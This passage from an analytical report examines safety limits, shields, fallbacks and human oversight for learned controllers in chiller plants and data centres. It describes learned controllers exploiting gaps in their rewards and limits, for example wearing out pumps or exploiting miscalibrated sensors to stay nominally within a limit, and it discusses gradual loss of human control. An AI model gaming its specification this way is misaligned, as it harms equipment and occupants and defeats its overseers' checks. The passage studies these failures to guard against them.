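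The theorems also assume conditions that a real plant may not meet. A controller that decides every five minutes can start a pump at most 144 times a day, so in this example the loss from wear is at most $144 a day. And some unlisted quantities don't conflict with saving energy. Running fewer chillers, for instance, saves electricity and puts fewer hours on the machines.

Fixed rules ignore many quantities too, but they don't search for new ways to save energy at the expense of those quantities. A fixed rule that wears out pumps does so in the same way every year, and the maintenance staff eventually learn why, whereas a learned controller may find a different saving after each retraining.

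One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the robot to keep every unmentioned feature at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain for the person. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because the list of such features is presumably long and unknown. A rough substitute in a plant is to keep commands close to those of the old rules, as Yang and colleagues do, since people have already lived with the side effects of those rules.

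The other remedy is for the person to revise the reward at regular intervals, so that it always covers the features that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. In the model, the person also sees the full state of the world before each revision, which a facility manager doesn't. A pump might show no sign of a summer of extra starts until it fails, and by then a controller that retrains daily will have changed about ninety times.

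### Oversight that survives on paper

Operators are supposed to catch what the limits miss, but sceptics doubt that they can. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do what these policies expect. They tend to defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they usually make the results worse. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

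Green's larger complaint is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to the people who run it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An off switch in a plant could shift blame in the same way, because after a breakdown the vendor could point out that the operator had been free to withdraw the controller at any time. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, argues for shifting liability towards the organisations that build AI products, because contracts often distance them from the harm their products cause.

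Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, such as sentencing, policing and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, and Google's operators had chosen to give up that judgement. He also accepts mostly automatic decisions where the task needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Choosing a chiller setpoint fits that description well.

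Choosing the 45°F limit requires a judgement, because it weighs the comfort of the people in the rooms against the owner's electricity bill. Green wants agencies to justify such early choices in writing and submit them for public approval before they adopt an algorithm. An envelope of hard limits concentrates the judgement at the stage he wants people to scrutinise, but somebody still has to scrutinise it. The US Food and Drug Administration did this for the iLet, but an office building usually has no equivalent reviewer.

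Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument about whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears. Elections and oversight boards might continue but have less and less influence over what the AI systems do. Companies that insisted on strict oversight could lose out to companies that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that this can happen even while each AI system follows its specification.

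A plant could follow the same path. While the plant needs operators, its owner has to employ skilled people and has a reason to listen to them. Once a learned controller runs it, the owner can leave a post empty when someone retires. After a few years, the off switch and the manual are still there, but the person on the night shift covers six buildings and has never run any of them by hand. This can happen without the controller breaking a limit or anyone deciding to give up control.

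Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about the future and offer few measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The plant example doesn't need that assumption, since today's controllers would be enough. The plant's situation is also much easier to reverse, because the owner can hire and train operators again. The owner can also check for a problem by switching the controller off on an ordinary day and seeing whether the staff can keep the water within its limits.

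### Tracking and tracing

None of these claims includes a standard for how much control is enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, and Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says it has remained rather vague in law. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they also meant to apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

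The tracking condition requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each command, so a self-tuning controller could in principle meet both.

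A learned cooling controller tracks the weather and the load well, but it can't respond to anything its sensors don't measure, such as the clinic being full. The manager set the 45°F limit to keep people comfortable and patients safe, but the controller responds only to the number. This makes no difference on most days, but on the August afternoon the clinic needs colder water and the controller leaves it at 44.8°F. Leaving out pump wear is hardly a moral matter, but the same kind of omission would be a moral matter if a controller saved electricity by evaporating more water in a town short of it.

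Tracing responsibility for a failure is harder. Suppose a pump fails after months of extra starts. The manager who wrote the limits knows the building but not the networks, and the vendor's engineers, who do know the networks, may never have seen the pump. The operator could have withdrawn the controller but saw nothing wrong. All of them contributed, but none both understood what the controller could do in this plant and accepted responsibility for it. The Trane trials came closer to meeting both conditions, because engineers with access to the networks worked with cooling experts.

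Old rules pass the tracing condition more easily, as long as someone remembers who wrote them, but they respond to fewer facts, so the test doesn't favour them in every respect. An owner could help a learned controller pass by making one person answerable for the limits, the reward and the retraining, and giving that person the knowledge and authority to stop any of them.

### Where the four views part

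Some of the disagreement is about facts. Both sides can accept that people who write limits make judgements in advance, and that a controller can trade away a quantity that neither its reward nor its limits protect. A plant's owner can measure whether the controller is making such trade-offs by counting pump starts and metering water before and after it takes over. The owner can also run a drill to check whether staff can still operate the plant without it. Whose judgement should settle a comfort limit is a question of values, which measurement can't answer.

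The views part on three questions:

- Can the people responsible write down limits that cover what they care about? Shields and constrained training both depend on this, and the sceptics doubt it.
- Do the limits and the fallback hold in a real plant, with its faulty sensors and short-staffed shifts? People who rely on layers and an off switch have the most at stake here.
- Who moves the limits once the controller is running, and who else finds out? An owner who can relax a limit without telling anyone can undo even a good list.

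## Can the people responsible write the limits down?

A shield enforces a rule that someone wrote, and a budget caps a cost that someone defined. If the written limits don't cover what people want, both methods can work perfectly while the plant does something nobody wanted. The Trane trials left an unusually detailed record of people trying to write limits for real buildings, and they were still writing them well after the controller started running.

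### Eighty-three inequalities

Before the trials, Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to list everything the controller had to respect. The managers had never thought about their requirements this way. A manager can easily spot a problem in a particular situation, but listing every possible problem in advance is much harder, and expressing that list mathematically is harder still.

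The list had 59 constraints on commands and 24 on sensor readings, all written as inequalities. Each constraint on readings had to apply to one sensor whose reading the controller's commands could affect. A manager could therefore require a certain water temperature to stay below 45°F, but could require the clinic to be comfortable only if a sensor measured comfort and the plant could change its reading.

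Some requirements were easy to state but no use to a controller that looked only 15 minutes ahead, such as balancing the chillers' running hours over several weeks. Others were hard to read even after someone had written them. Luo and colleagues give one example:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂)))).

They explain only that t₁ is a temperature and that the other symbols are a mixture of sensor readings and values chosen by the facility manager, which may change over time. The formula has the shape of a reset schedule, a common device that adjusts a limit to some other reading. Suppose that t₁ is the chilled-water temperature and o₁ the outdoor temperature, and that the manager has chosen l₁ = 48, h₁ = 42, l₂ = 60, h₂ = 90 and h₃ = 50, all in °F. The formula then reads from the inside out:

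- The fraction draws a straight line, which falls from 48°F when it is 60°F outside to 42°F when it is 90°F outside.
- The inner "min" stops the line from rising above 48°F on cooler days, and the "max" stops it from falling below 42°F on hotter ones.
- The 3 adds a tolerance of three degrees.
- The outer "min" sets a ceiling of 50°F whatever the weather.

The table works through three days. The last column shows what happens if someone types the values of l₁ and h₁ the wrong way round.

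| Outdoor temperature | Straight line | After both stops | Plus 3 | Limit on the water | Limit with l₁ and h₁ swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50°F | 50 | 48 | 51 | 50°F | 50°F |
| 75°F | 45 | 45 | 48 | 48°F | 50°F |
| 95°F | 41 | 42 | 45 | 45°F | 50°F |

With the values swapped, the limit is 50°F in all weather. The program reports no error, and the limit is correct on cool days. On the hottest days, though, the water could be five degrees too warm and still be within the limit. A facility manager would probably miss this in the formula but would see at once that 50°F water is too warm on a 95°F day. Managers could therefore check limits better by looking at worked cases than by reading the inequalities. Luo and colleagues found a similar mistake in practice, when some sensors reported in different units from those of the constants in the constraints.

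### When the limits allow nothing

Reasonable limits can also contradict each other. Suppose three people each add one limit to the list for a chiller plant:

- The chiller manufacturer requires at least 900 gallons of water a minute through each running chiller, so that the water inside doesn't freeze.
- The facility manager wants at least two chillers running while the clinic is open, so that one breakdown doesn't leave it without cooling.
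- The maintenance engineer allows at most 1,600 gallons a minute in total while a pump is out for repair.

Any two of these limits can be met together, but all three cannot, because two chillers need 1,800 gallons and the pumps may deliver only 1,600. Without the engineer's limit, two chillers can run on 1,800 gallons. Without the manager's, one chiller can run on anything from 900 to 1,600. Without the manufacturer's, two chillers can run on 800 each. The conflict arises only when a pump is under repair during clinic hours, so the list could pass months of testing.

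A program can detect the conflict, but it has no basis for choosing which limit to relax. Running each chiller on 800 gallons puts the machines at risk, running one chiller puts the clinic at risk, and pumping 1,800 gallons puts the remaining pumps at risk. Returning the plant to its old rules doesn't avoid the choice, because they also have to run some number of chillers at some flow. They will break one of the three limits without anyone having decided which.

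Luo and colleagues ran into this problem in operation. At some decision steps, the controller produced no command because the filtering had removed every candidate. They identified the conflicting constraints and worked out a correction with Trane. Some of the trouble came from custom values a facility manager had picked, and the engineers had to ask the manager which constraints the plant really needed. They call the process error-prone.

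### Too tight and too loose

When the limits rule out every command, the problem is obvious. A limit that is merely too tight is harder to spot, because the controller keeps running but can't save energy. The team used the old rules as a comparison. These rules sometimes broke a sensor limit, which meant that the limit itself might be at fault. The engineers also regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times they found that the old rules had taken a step that the learned controller would have chosen if the limits had allowed it. They and Trane then relaxed the limits.

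This comparison is much worse at finding limits that are too loose or missing. These gaps show up when the learned controller does something the old rules would never do, but so do many of the savings. Someone has to judge whether each unfamiliar command is a saving or a harm that nobody thought to forbid, such as the extra wear on pumps in the earlier example. The corrections that Luo and colleagues describe all loosened limits or removed conflicts. Their limits may have had no gaps that mattered in three months, but their method was not good at finding any.

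Soft limits require people to say how much energy avoiding each breach is worth, and the team understandably had difficulty getting them to do it. A manager may know that 46°F water is too warm but have no idea whether avoiding ten minutes of it is worth 20 kilowatt-hours or 200, and there were 24 constraints on readings to value this way.

The team had the controller predict energy use over a fixed period, partly because facility managers find this easier to follow than a discounted sum over the indefinite future. The team also avoided a network that outputs commands directly, partly because it would have required careful tuning of the trade-offs among all the goals and constraints.

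### Knowledge in the open or a private negotiation

On a favourable reading of this record, writing the limits down forced people to state what they had known only from experience. The managers' requirements became 83 inequalities that a successor could read, and the work exposed facts that nobody seems to have known, such as that the old rules broke some of the limits. Some of the lessons also carried over, since the team found faulty data at the first site and then made a checklist that made the same job much quicker at the second.

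Luo and colleagues name engineers, Trane and the facility managers as taking part in setting the limits. They mention no tenant of the commercial building, and no doctor from its clinic, who helped. They adjusted the limits until "the outcomes agreed with our expectations", but the expectations were those of specialists who also wanted the trial to save energy, and looser limits generally allow larger savings.

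The objection is weak for most of the limits. Few tenants could say anything useful about the minimum flow through a condenser, and relaxing a limit to match what the old rules already did should leave occupants no worse off. But the objection is strong for the few limits that determine how warm the rooms may get. An owner could show tenants those limits, with worked examples, and leave the rest to engineers.

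In the trials, specialists wrote limits that were good enough to run two cooling plants, but they had to correct them while the plants ran. That was acceptable for cooling, but the makers of an insulin pump can't wait until it is in use to find out which limits are wrong.

### Inferring limits from what experts do

If experts recognise good operation more easily than they can describe it, a program might work out the limits from their behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives a method for this. The program starts with a model of the system, a known reward and records of an expert at work, then looks for places where the expert passed up reward. If the expert keeps avoiding a higher-reward option, some unstated limit probably rules it out.

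The method assumes that, without limits, the probability of a course of action is proportional to e^R, where R is its reward. For each possible constraint, the program adds up the probability of everything that constraint would forbid. Among the constraints that forbid nothing the expert did, it picks the one with the largest total. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on this method, calls the procedure greedy because the program starts with no constraints and keeps adding the one that best explains the records.

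Suppose an operator has four ways to run a chiller plant on warm afternoons, and the reward depends only on energy use. In the records, the operator usually runs two chillers with water at 44°F and sometimes runs three.

| Plan for the afternoon | Reward | Expected share with no limits | Expected share with both inferred limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the second chiller on and off every half hour | 0 | 47% | 0% |
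| Run two chillers with water at 46°F | −0.5 | 29% | 0% |
| Run two chillers with water at 44°F | −1 | 17% | 73% |
| Run three chillers with water at 44°F | −2 | 6% | 27% |

The program first adds a ban on rapid switching, because that ban would remove 47% of the expected behaviour, and then adds a ban on water above 45°F. It can't add a ban on running three chillers, because the operator has run three. Together, the two bans raise the probability of the operator's usual choice from 17% to 73% without anyone having to write them.

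People still supply the model, the reward and the records, and they have to make sure the records contain no violations. Scobee and Sastry point out that the program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the operator once let the water reach 46°F during a repair, the program could no longer infer the 45°F limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the same two assumptions, that the demonstrations are valid and the rewards are known. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to systems with an element of chance and estimate the expert's risk tolerance along with the constraints.

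The Trane plants show how these assumptions could fail. Their old rules sometimes broke the sensor limits, so a program that learned limits from records of the rules' operation would have missed them. The rules also used a fixed temperature target for the water from the cooling tower, although colder water often saved energy. A program built on the assumption that the rules were meant to save energy could have treated this fixed target as a limit and blocked one of the learned controller's best improvements.

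Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. For the second test, they first learned a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, then used the new recordings to infer where the obstacle was. A walker has an obvious reason to avoid an obstacle, but an operator may avoid a setting because of a real danger or out of old habit, and the records look the same in both cases. But the inferred limits are explicit, and managers find particular cases easy to judge, so a facility manager could go through the limits and reject those that come from habit.

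### Learning a filter from safe runs

A program can also learn which commands are safe without producing a list of limits. Fiorino (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on records of safe operation. The network scores every available command based on the history so far, and a filter removes those that score below a threshold. An ordinary learner then chooses among the rest.

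The first test was a grid of 25 squares with two fixed traps and one that moved in a regular cycle. The network learned from 325 safe routes, none of them the best. A learner then trained behind the filter for 35,215 steps without hitting a trap and found the shortest route to the goal, which took eight steps. The same learner needed 17 steps when trained only on the recorded routes, so the one trained behind the filter had not simply copied the examples.

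The second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with one virtual teenager whom Fiorino chose as the most unstable of the 30 available patients. The controller chose among 15 insulin rates, and each run covered about 18 hours with two meals at fixed times. The network learned from 900 runs in which glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

| Training over 1,083,000 steps | Steps with unsafe glucose | Share of all steps |
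|---|---|---|
| With the learned filter | 10,152 | 0.9% |
| Without it | 245,859 | 22.7% |

The filter prevented about 96% of the unsafe steps. Each step lasts three minutes, so the remaining 10,152 add up to about 21 days of unsafe glucose levels in roughly six years of simulated time. The count combines high and low readings, although low ones are much more dangerous in the short term. After training, with the filter removed, the controller kept glucose in range 99.5% of the time over 100 runs.

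Fiorino presents the method as a way to avoid writing explicit constraints, but a person still had to write the most important one, that safe meant 70 to 180, before anyone could select the safe runs. The program worked out which doses lead out of that range, replacing the model of the patient's body that a shield would have needed. This saves effort when the system is hard to model, but it doesn't help people who can't say what safe means.

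A person also has to choose examples that cover enough of the safe states. Fiorino warns that if the example routes never entered a particular square, the filter would treat it as unsafe at all times. The filter would then enforce a limit that no one wrote or can look up.

The threshold also can't detect when no dose is safe. The scores for the 15 insulin rates always add up to 100%, so at least one rate must score about 6.7% or more. That is above the 5% threshold, so at least one rate always passes, even when none is safe. The training program stops the run if no command passes, and Fiorino reports that this never happened, but with these settings it couldn't have. The Trane controller gave up control when its limits left it no command, whereas this filter would recommend the least bad dose without any warning. The designer would need a separate check to detect that the patient had no safe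 dose.

### Letting a language model set the price

Language models can also do another part of the drafting, which is turning a plain request into a reward. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for data centres, where operators keep adding servers and customers keep changing the temperatures they will accept. Training a new controller for each change takes time, and people who adjust cooling by hand make mistakes. The paper cites a planned upgrade at a Singapore data centre in 2023, where a misconfigured chilled-water system caused overheating and disrupted banking services.

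An operator states the goal in words, such as minimising cooling power while maintaining the temperature of a particular hall, and gives the range of server loads and temperature bounds to prepare for. A language model writes several candidate rewards as code. The system trains trial controllers with each reward at the extremes of the range and measures how far they stray outside the bounds, and the language model uses the results to improve the code. With the best reward, the system then trains controllers for many combinations of load and bounds. A second network learns from these controllers to generate one for any combination in between, without further training.

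One of the rewards that the language model wrote starts at 1 point, subtracts 0.2 for every degree Celsius between the room and its target, and subtracts 0.5 for every 100,000 units of power. If the power readings are in watts, one degree counts as much as 40 kilowatts. The Trane team found it very hard to get people to state this kind of trade-off, and here it appears as a default value in generated code. A one-degree change would rarely save 40 kilowatts in a room with a 100-kilowatt load, so the reward usually favors staying near the target. But the code also stops the total at −1, so when the plant and servers draw 100 kilowatts, a room 8°C off target scores the same as one 12°C off.

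The operator's bounds do provide a check, because the system tests each reward against them before using it. Without the tests at the extremes, temperature breaches grew in four of the five simulated tasks and shrank in the fifth. The table compares the full system with other ways of using a language model. Its columns give the lowest and highest average temperature violation among the five tasks.

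| What the language model does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the reward, tested at the extremes (DCoPilot) | 0.01°C | 0.19°C |
| Writes the code of a conventional feedback controller | 0.05°C | 0.36°C |
| Writes a reward for one set of conditions | 0.99°C | 8.78°C |
| Chooses each command itself | 3.13°C | 5.90°C |

Li and colleagues write that the alternatives all had violations of at least 0.77°C, but their own results show much smaller violations for the conventional controller. DCoPilot has a small advantage over that controller, and on the tasks that measured power, it reduced the ratio of total power to server power by 0–7%. DCoPilot did much better than a learner that had to retrain. In a 40-day simulation with changes on days 14 and 28, its violations stayed below 0.1°C, while the retraining learner's reached 4°C.

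All these tests ran in simulation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system has only soft limits, with no guarantee that they will hold while the plant is running. They leave a separate safety layer to future work, and someone would have to write its limits. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model by 2026, and a newer one might write better code. That code would still depend on a guess about how much a degree matters to the people in charge, unless they specified it.

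An operator could review this reward in a few minutes, since it is about thirty lines long. Reviewing the controllers is harder. When a customer agrees to 26°C instead of 25°C, the operator enters the new temperature and the second network immediately produces a controller for it. The operator has then approved a temperature before anyone has run the controller that will try to hold it.

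## Do the limits and the fallback hold in the real plant?

A program that enforces the 45°F limit compares 45 with a sensor reading or a model's forecast of that reading. The limit protects the building only if the reading or forecast stays close to the real water temperature. When it doesn't, the building depends on whatever takes over from the learned controller.

### A 47°F command under a 45°F limit

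At one of the Trane plants, each chiller had its own sensor, which its feedback loop used to hold the setpoint. A master sensor in the shared supply pipe measured the water leaving the plant, and the 45°F limit applied to that sensor. Luo and colleagues report that a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so setting the chiller to 45°F gave a master reading of 43°F. The learned controller learned this offset from the data and set the chiller to 47°F. This raised the master reading to 45°F, exactly at the limit, and saved energy because the water needed less cooling.

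Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement because the controller had corrected for a miscalibrated sensor. They are right if the chiller's sensor was faulty, but the readings would have been the same if the master sensor had been faulty instead.

| Faulty sensor | Chiller's sensor | Master sensor | Real water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chiller's, which reads 2°F too high | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F |
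| The master, which reads 2°F too low | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |

In the second case, the reading is within the limit but the water temperature isn't. Neither the controller nor an operator looking at the same two readings can tell which case applies, but a technician with a third thermometer could find out in minutes. The first case seems more likely, since Luo and colleagues also show records in which recalibrating the chillers' sensors made their readings jump.

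A two-degree sensor error matters little in an office, but it matters more where a limit is close to the point of damage. Suppose a lower limit of 35°F is meant to keep the water inside a chiller from freezing, and the sensor reads 3°F too high. When the sensor reads 35°F, the water is already at 32°F, its freezing point.

A learned controller also makes sensor errors more harmful. With a 45°F limit, rules that hold the water at 42°F leave a three-degree margin for error, while a controller that saves energy by running at 45°F leaves none. If the controller can choose where to send the load, it will tend to favour equipment whose sensor errors save energy. Suppose a plant has two supply loops, each with a 45°F limit, and one loop's sensor reads a degree too low. That loop can run at a real 46°F, so it takes less energy to cool, and the controller will learn to send more of the load there.

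The correction can also become wrong suddenly, if a technician fixes the chiller's sensor and a 47°F setpoint starts to produce 47°F water. The networks retrain every day, but on all the data collected so far. A month of data holds about 10,000 examples and a day adds about 300, so after the first day, examples from before the repair outnumber those from after it by more than thirty to one. Unless the networks can infer the change from the current readings, the controller will keep setting 47°F and break the limit, which could return the plant to its rules.

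Some faults never show up as a breach of a limit. Luo and colleagues found sensors in the plant's records that were stuck on one value, and a sensor stuck at 44°F will always meet a 45°F limit, however warm the water gets. Their program also fills short gaps in the readings with an earlier reading. An owner can catch some of these faults with a simple check. Whenever only one chiller is running, its sensor and the master sensor measure the same water, so a program could compare their readings and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a degree.

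### When the envelope acts on a false reading

A wrong reading can also make the envelope itself dangerous, as it did on Qantas Flight 72. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when one of its three air data units began to send bursts of false values. The aircraft's flight computers used rules written by engineers rather than a learned controller. Under some of those rules, the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall if the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

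The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) traced the failure to the way the computers filtered out false readings. When a value jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers treated it as real. They reacted to a stall that wasn't happening and pitched the nose down twice in three minutes. The dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

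The aircraft had three air data units so it could survive the failure of one. The fault was in the program that combined their readings, and the Bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. A 2,000-hour trial, like the one in a production data centre, provides very little evidence about combinations of sensor faults this rare.

A chiller plant can have a slower version of the same problem. If its control software stops every chiller when a reading falls below the freezing limit, one false reading of 30°F cuts off cooling to the whole building. The designer has to decide in advance what the software should do when a limit's sensor looks wrong, and enforcing the limit anyway is not always the cautious choice.

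### States that no sensor shows

A shield looks up the plant's current state and permits the commands that are safe in that state. In the water tank, the state was mostly a level that a sensor could read. In other plants, sensors don't measure some important parts of the state, such as whether a standby chiller would start if needed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) gives an early answer. Its shield keeps a list of every state the system could be in, given all the readings and commands so far, and permits a command only if it is safe from every state on the list. If the standby chiller may have failed without raising an alarm, the list contains both "ready" and "failed", so the shield forbids any command that relies on the standby. A successful test start removes "failed".

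The engineers don't need to know how likely each change is, only which changes are possible. If the shield only has to keep the plant out of certain states, the model may include changes that never happen in the real plant, but it must not leave out any that do. If the shield must also keep a goal within reach, the model has to list exactly the changes that can happen. Carr and colleagues say that with anything less, a shield generally can't give the same hard guarantees.

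The shield was tested in six simulated grid worlds, where a learner had to reach a target or catch an opponent without hitting hazards. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the table gives the average number of episodes with a violation.

| Training method | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield on throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield on for 1,000 episodes, then switched off | 1,867 | 502 |
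| Shield on for 1,000 episodes, then faded out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros depend on a model that included every possible change in the simulator, which is easy to build when the same researchers have access to both the model and the simulator. The last two rows are relevant to plants where someone might bypass the shield for maintenance. A learner that lost its shield suddenly went back to frequent violations, while one that lost it gradually had time to learn what the shield had been preventing.

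A list of possible states ignores how likely each one is. With noisy sensors, almost every state stays on the list, so the shield forbids almost every action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, ran Carr and colleagues' shield on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, using error rates from a real camera system. The shield blocked nearly every run from the first step.

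Scarbro and Mangal's own shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state. Suppose it puts the chance that a pump is running at 40 to 60%, and the flow sensor then reads "normal". Tests have shown that the sensor reads "normal" 70 to 90% of the time when the pump is running and 20 to 40% of the time when it isn't. The least favourable combination is a prior chance of 40% with sensor rates of 70% and 40%, which gives

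(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%.

The most favourable combination gives 87%, and the midpoints of the ranges give 73%. If a command is safe only when the pump is running and the designer requires 60% confidence that it is, a shield that uses the midpoints permits the command. Scarbro and Mangal's shield uses the 54% and blocks it.

Each shield ran 200 times at each of several confidence thresholds. A run could end in a failure, get stuck because the shield blocked every command, or finish safely. The table shows two of the tasks, with each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

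| What the shield uses | Runway: failed | Runway: stuck | Grid with obstacles: failed | Grid with obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| All readings, with one best estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| All readings, with worst-case ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The worst-case shield failed less often than the one with a single estimate, but it still failed in a quarter of its runs on the runway. In a third task, where one reading almost identified the state, the choice of shield hardly mattered, and 97 to 99% of runs finished safely at the best settings. The worst-case calculation was also impractical for the two larger models, which had 82 and 344 states, far fewer than a chiller plant with 50 sensor readings has.

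The formal guarantee also weakens quickly as decisions accumulate. If each command has at least a 95% chance of keeping the system safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe through all 20 steps of the runway task is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Over the 288 decisions a chiller controller makes in a day, it is less than one in a million.

### Safe in a hundred trials

An owner who lacks a good model and relies on thorough testing instead may miss unsafe behaviour in the learned controller. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers to steer a particle to a target past obstacles, and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program, which covers every possible input instead of a sample, found inputs on which each of them would behave unsafely. None of the hundreds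 of controllers they analysed was safe on all inputs.

A clean record over 100 trials is weak evidence, since a controller that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. Corsi and colleagues measured the five controllers again without a shield and found collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. With a shield, which changed between 5% and 11% of the commands, there were no collisions. Checking every command carried an overhead of 31 to 40 times.

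To reduce that overhead, they map the inputs for which the verification program can prove the controller safe, and run the shield only on the rest. This is useful for a robot that must react in milliseconds, but a chiller controller has about a minute for each decision, so it has time to run the shield on every input. The map also applies to only one version of the controller, so a plant that retrains its controller nightly would need a new map every day.

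### Shields for plants that nobody has measured exactly

Most shields of 2026 no longer assume that engineers know the plant's probabilities. The program and the engineers estimate them from data, and a robust shield then assumes the worst values consistent with the data. These worst-case values differ greatly from the simple estimates when failures are rare. Suppose a standby chiller has started on every attempt. The table compares the simple estimate of its failure rate with the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/n) after n starts without a failure.

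| Starts so far, with no failures | Simple estimate | Highest failure rate the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 31% |
| 100 | 0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.37% |

If the designer tolerates a 1% chance that the standby fails, a shield built on the simple estimate relies on the standby after ten starts. A robust shield needs about 370 starts, or about a year at one start a day. The actual number would be higher because the program has to divide its margin of error among all the uncertain numbers in the model.

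Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a shield keeps its promised level of safety as long as the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges. They compared it with a shield built on simple estimates on three simulated tasks, each in two versions, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and command. With few or a moderate number of samples, the simple shield earned high rewards but often missed the required level of safety. The robust shield met the requirement whenever the program could build one. In one task, too few samples made the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the samples increased, the robust shield's rewards came close to those of a shield that knew the exact probabilities.

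Each safety measurement used 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to distinguish a 99% chance of staying safe from a 97% chance. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment. The method also needs samples of every command in every state, including dangerous ones. A simulator can supply them, but no owner would start a real chiller 20,000 times to measure how often it fails.

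Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data while the learner is training. Engineers specify which changes are possible, and the program estimates their probabilities from what happens and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. Suppose the data put the risk of some command between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the command, so the program may never get the data that would show the risk to be 12%. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows the command, so the program learns the real risk by running the command and accepting that risk. The designer has to choose between the two, and the choice can matter more than the 20% limit.

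Their shield also keeps running when no command meets the limit, permitting the safest available command and any others that are nearly as safe. This is sensible if the system has no fallback. In a plant that has one, the operator should at least get an alarm, because the controller is then exceeding the risk that people approved.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same while the program learns. But a chiller ages, so some of the successful starts in a year's records come from when the machine was younger. The designer can discard old records, but if the program keeps only the last 100 starts, those are too few to show that the failure rate is below 3.6%.

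### What sets off a withdrawal

Since neither sensors nor models are fully reliable, the handover to the fallback matters a great deal. The plant's condition at handover depends on what triggered the switch.

| Trigger | Where designers use it | Condition of the plant at handover |
|---|---|---|
| A limit broken by more than a tolerated amount | Trane trials; Google's failover also follows a breach | Already outside a limit |
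| No permitted command, or a software fault | Trane trials | Possibly close to several limits at once |
| Frequent violations | Hotel valve controller, so far only in shadow mode | Outside its targets much of the time |
| Lost connection to the program | A risk wherever the program runs in the cloud, as Google's does | Anything, often normal |
| A person's decision | Trane trials and Google | Anything, perhaps with a fault nobody has explained |

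In the first three rows, the fallback takes over when the plant is already in difficulty. It may also have the same bad information, because the old rules rely on the same sensors as the learned controller. If a faulty sensor triggers the handover, the old rules will read that faulty sensor too.

In the Trane trials, most of the limits also stopped applying when the old rules took over, because the 83 inequalities were part of the learned controller's configuration. Only the building management system's own safety checks applied under both. This did little harm in plants that had run on their old rules for years, but a limit that protects a machine belongs in the building management system, where it still applies after the learned controller is withdrawn.

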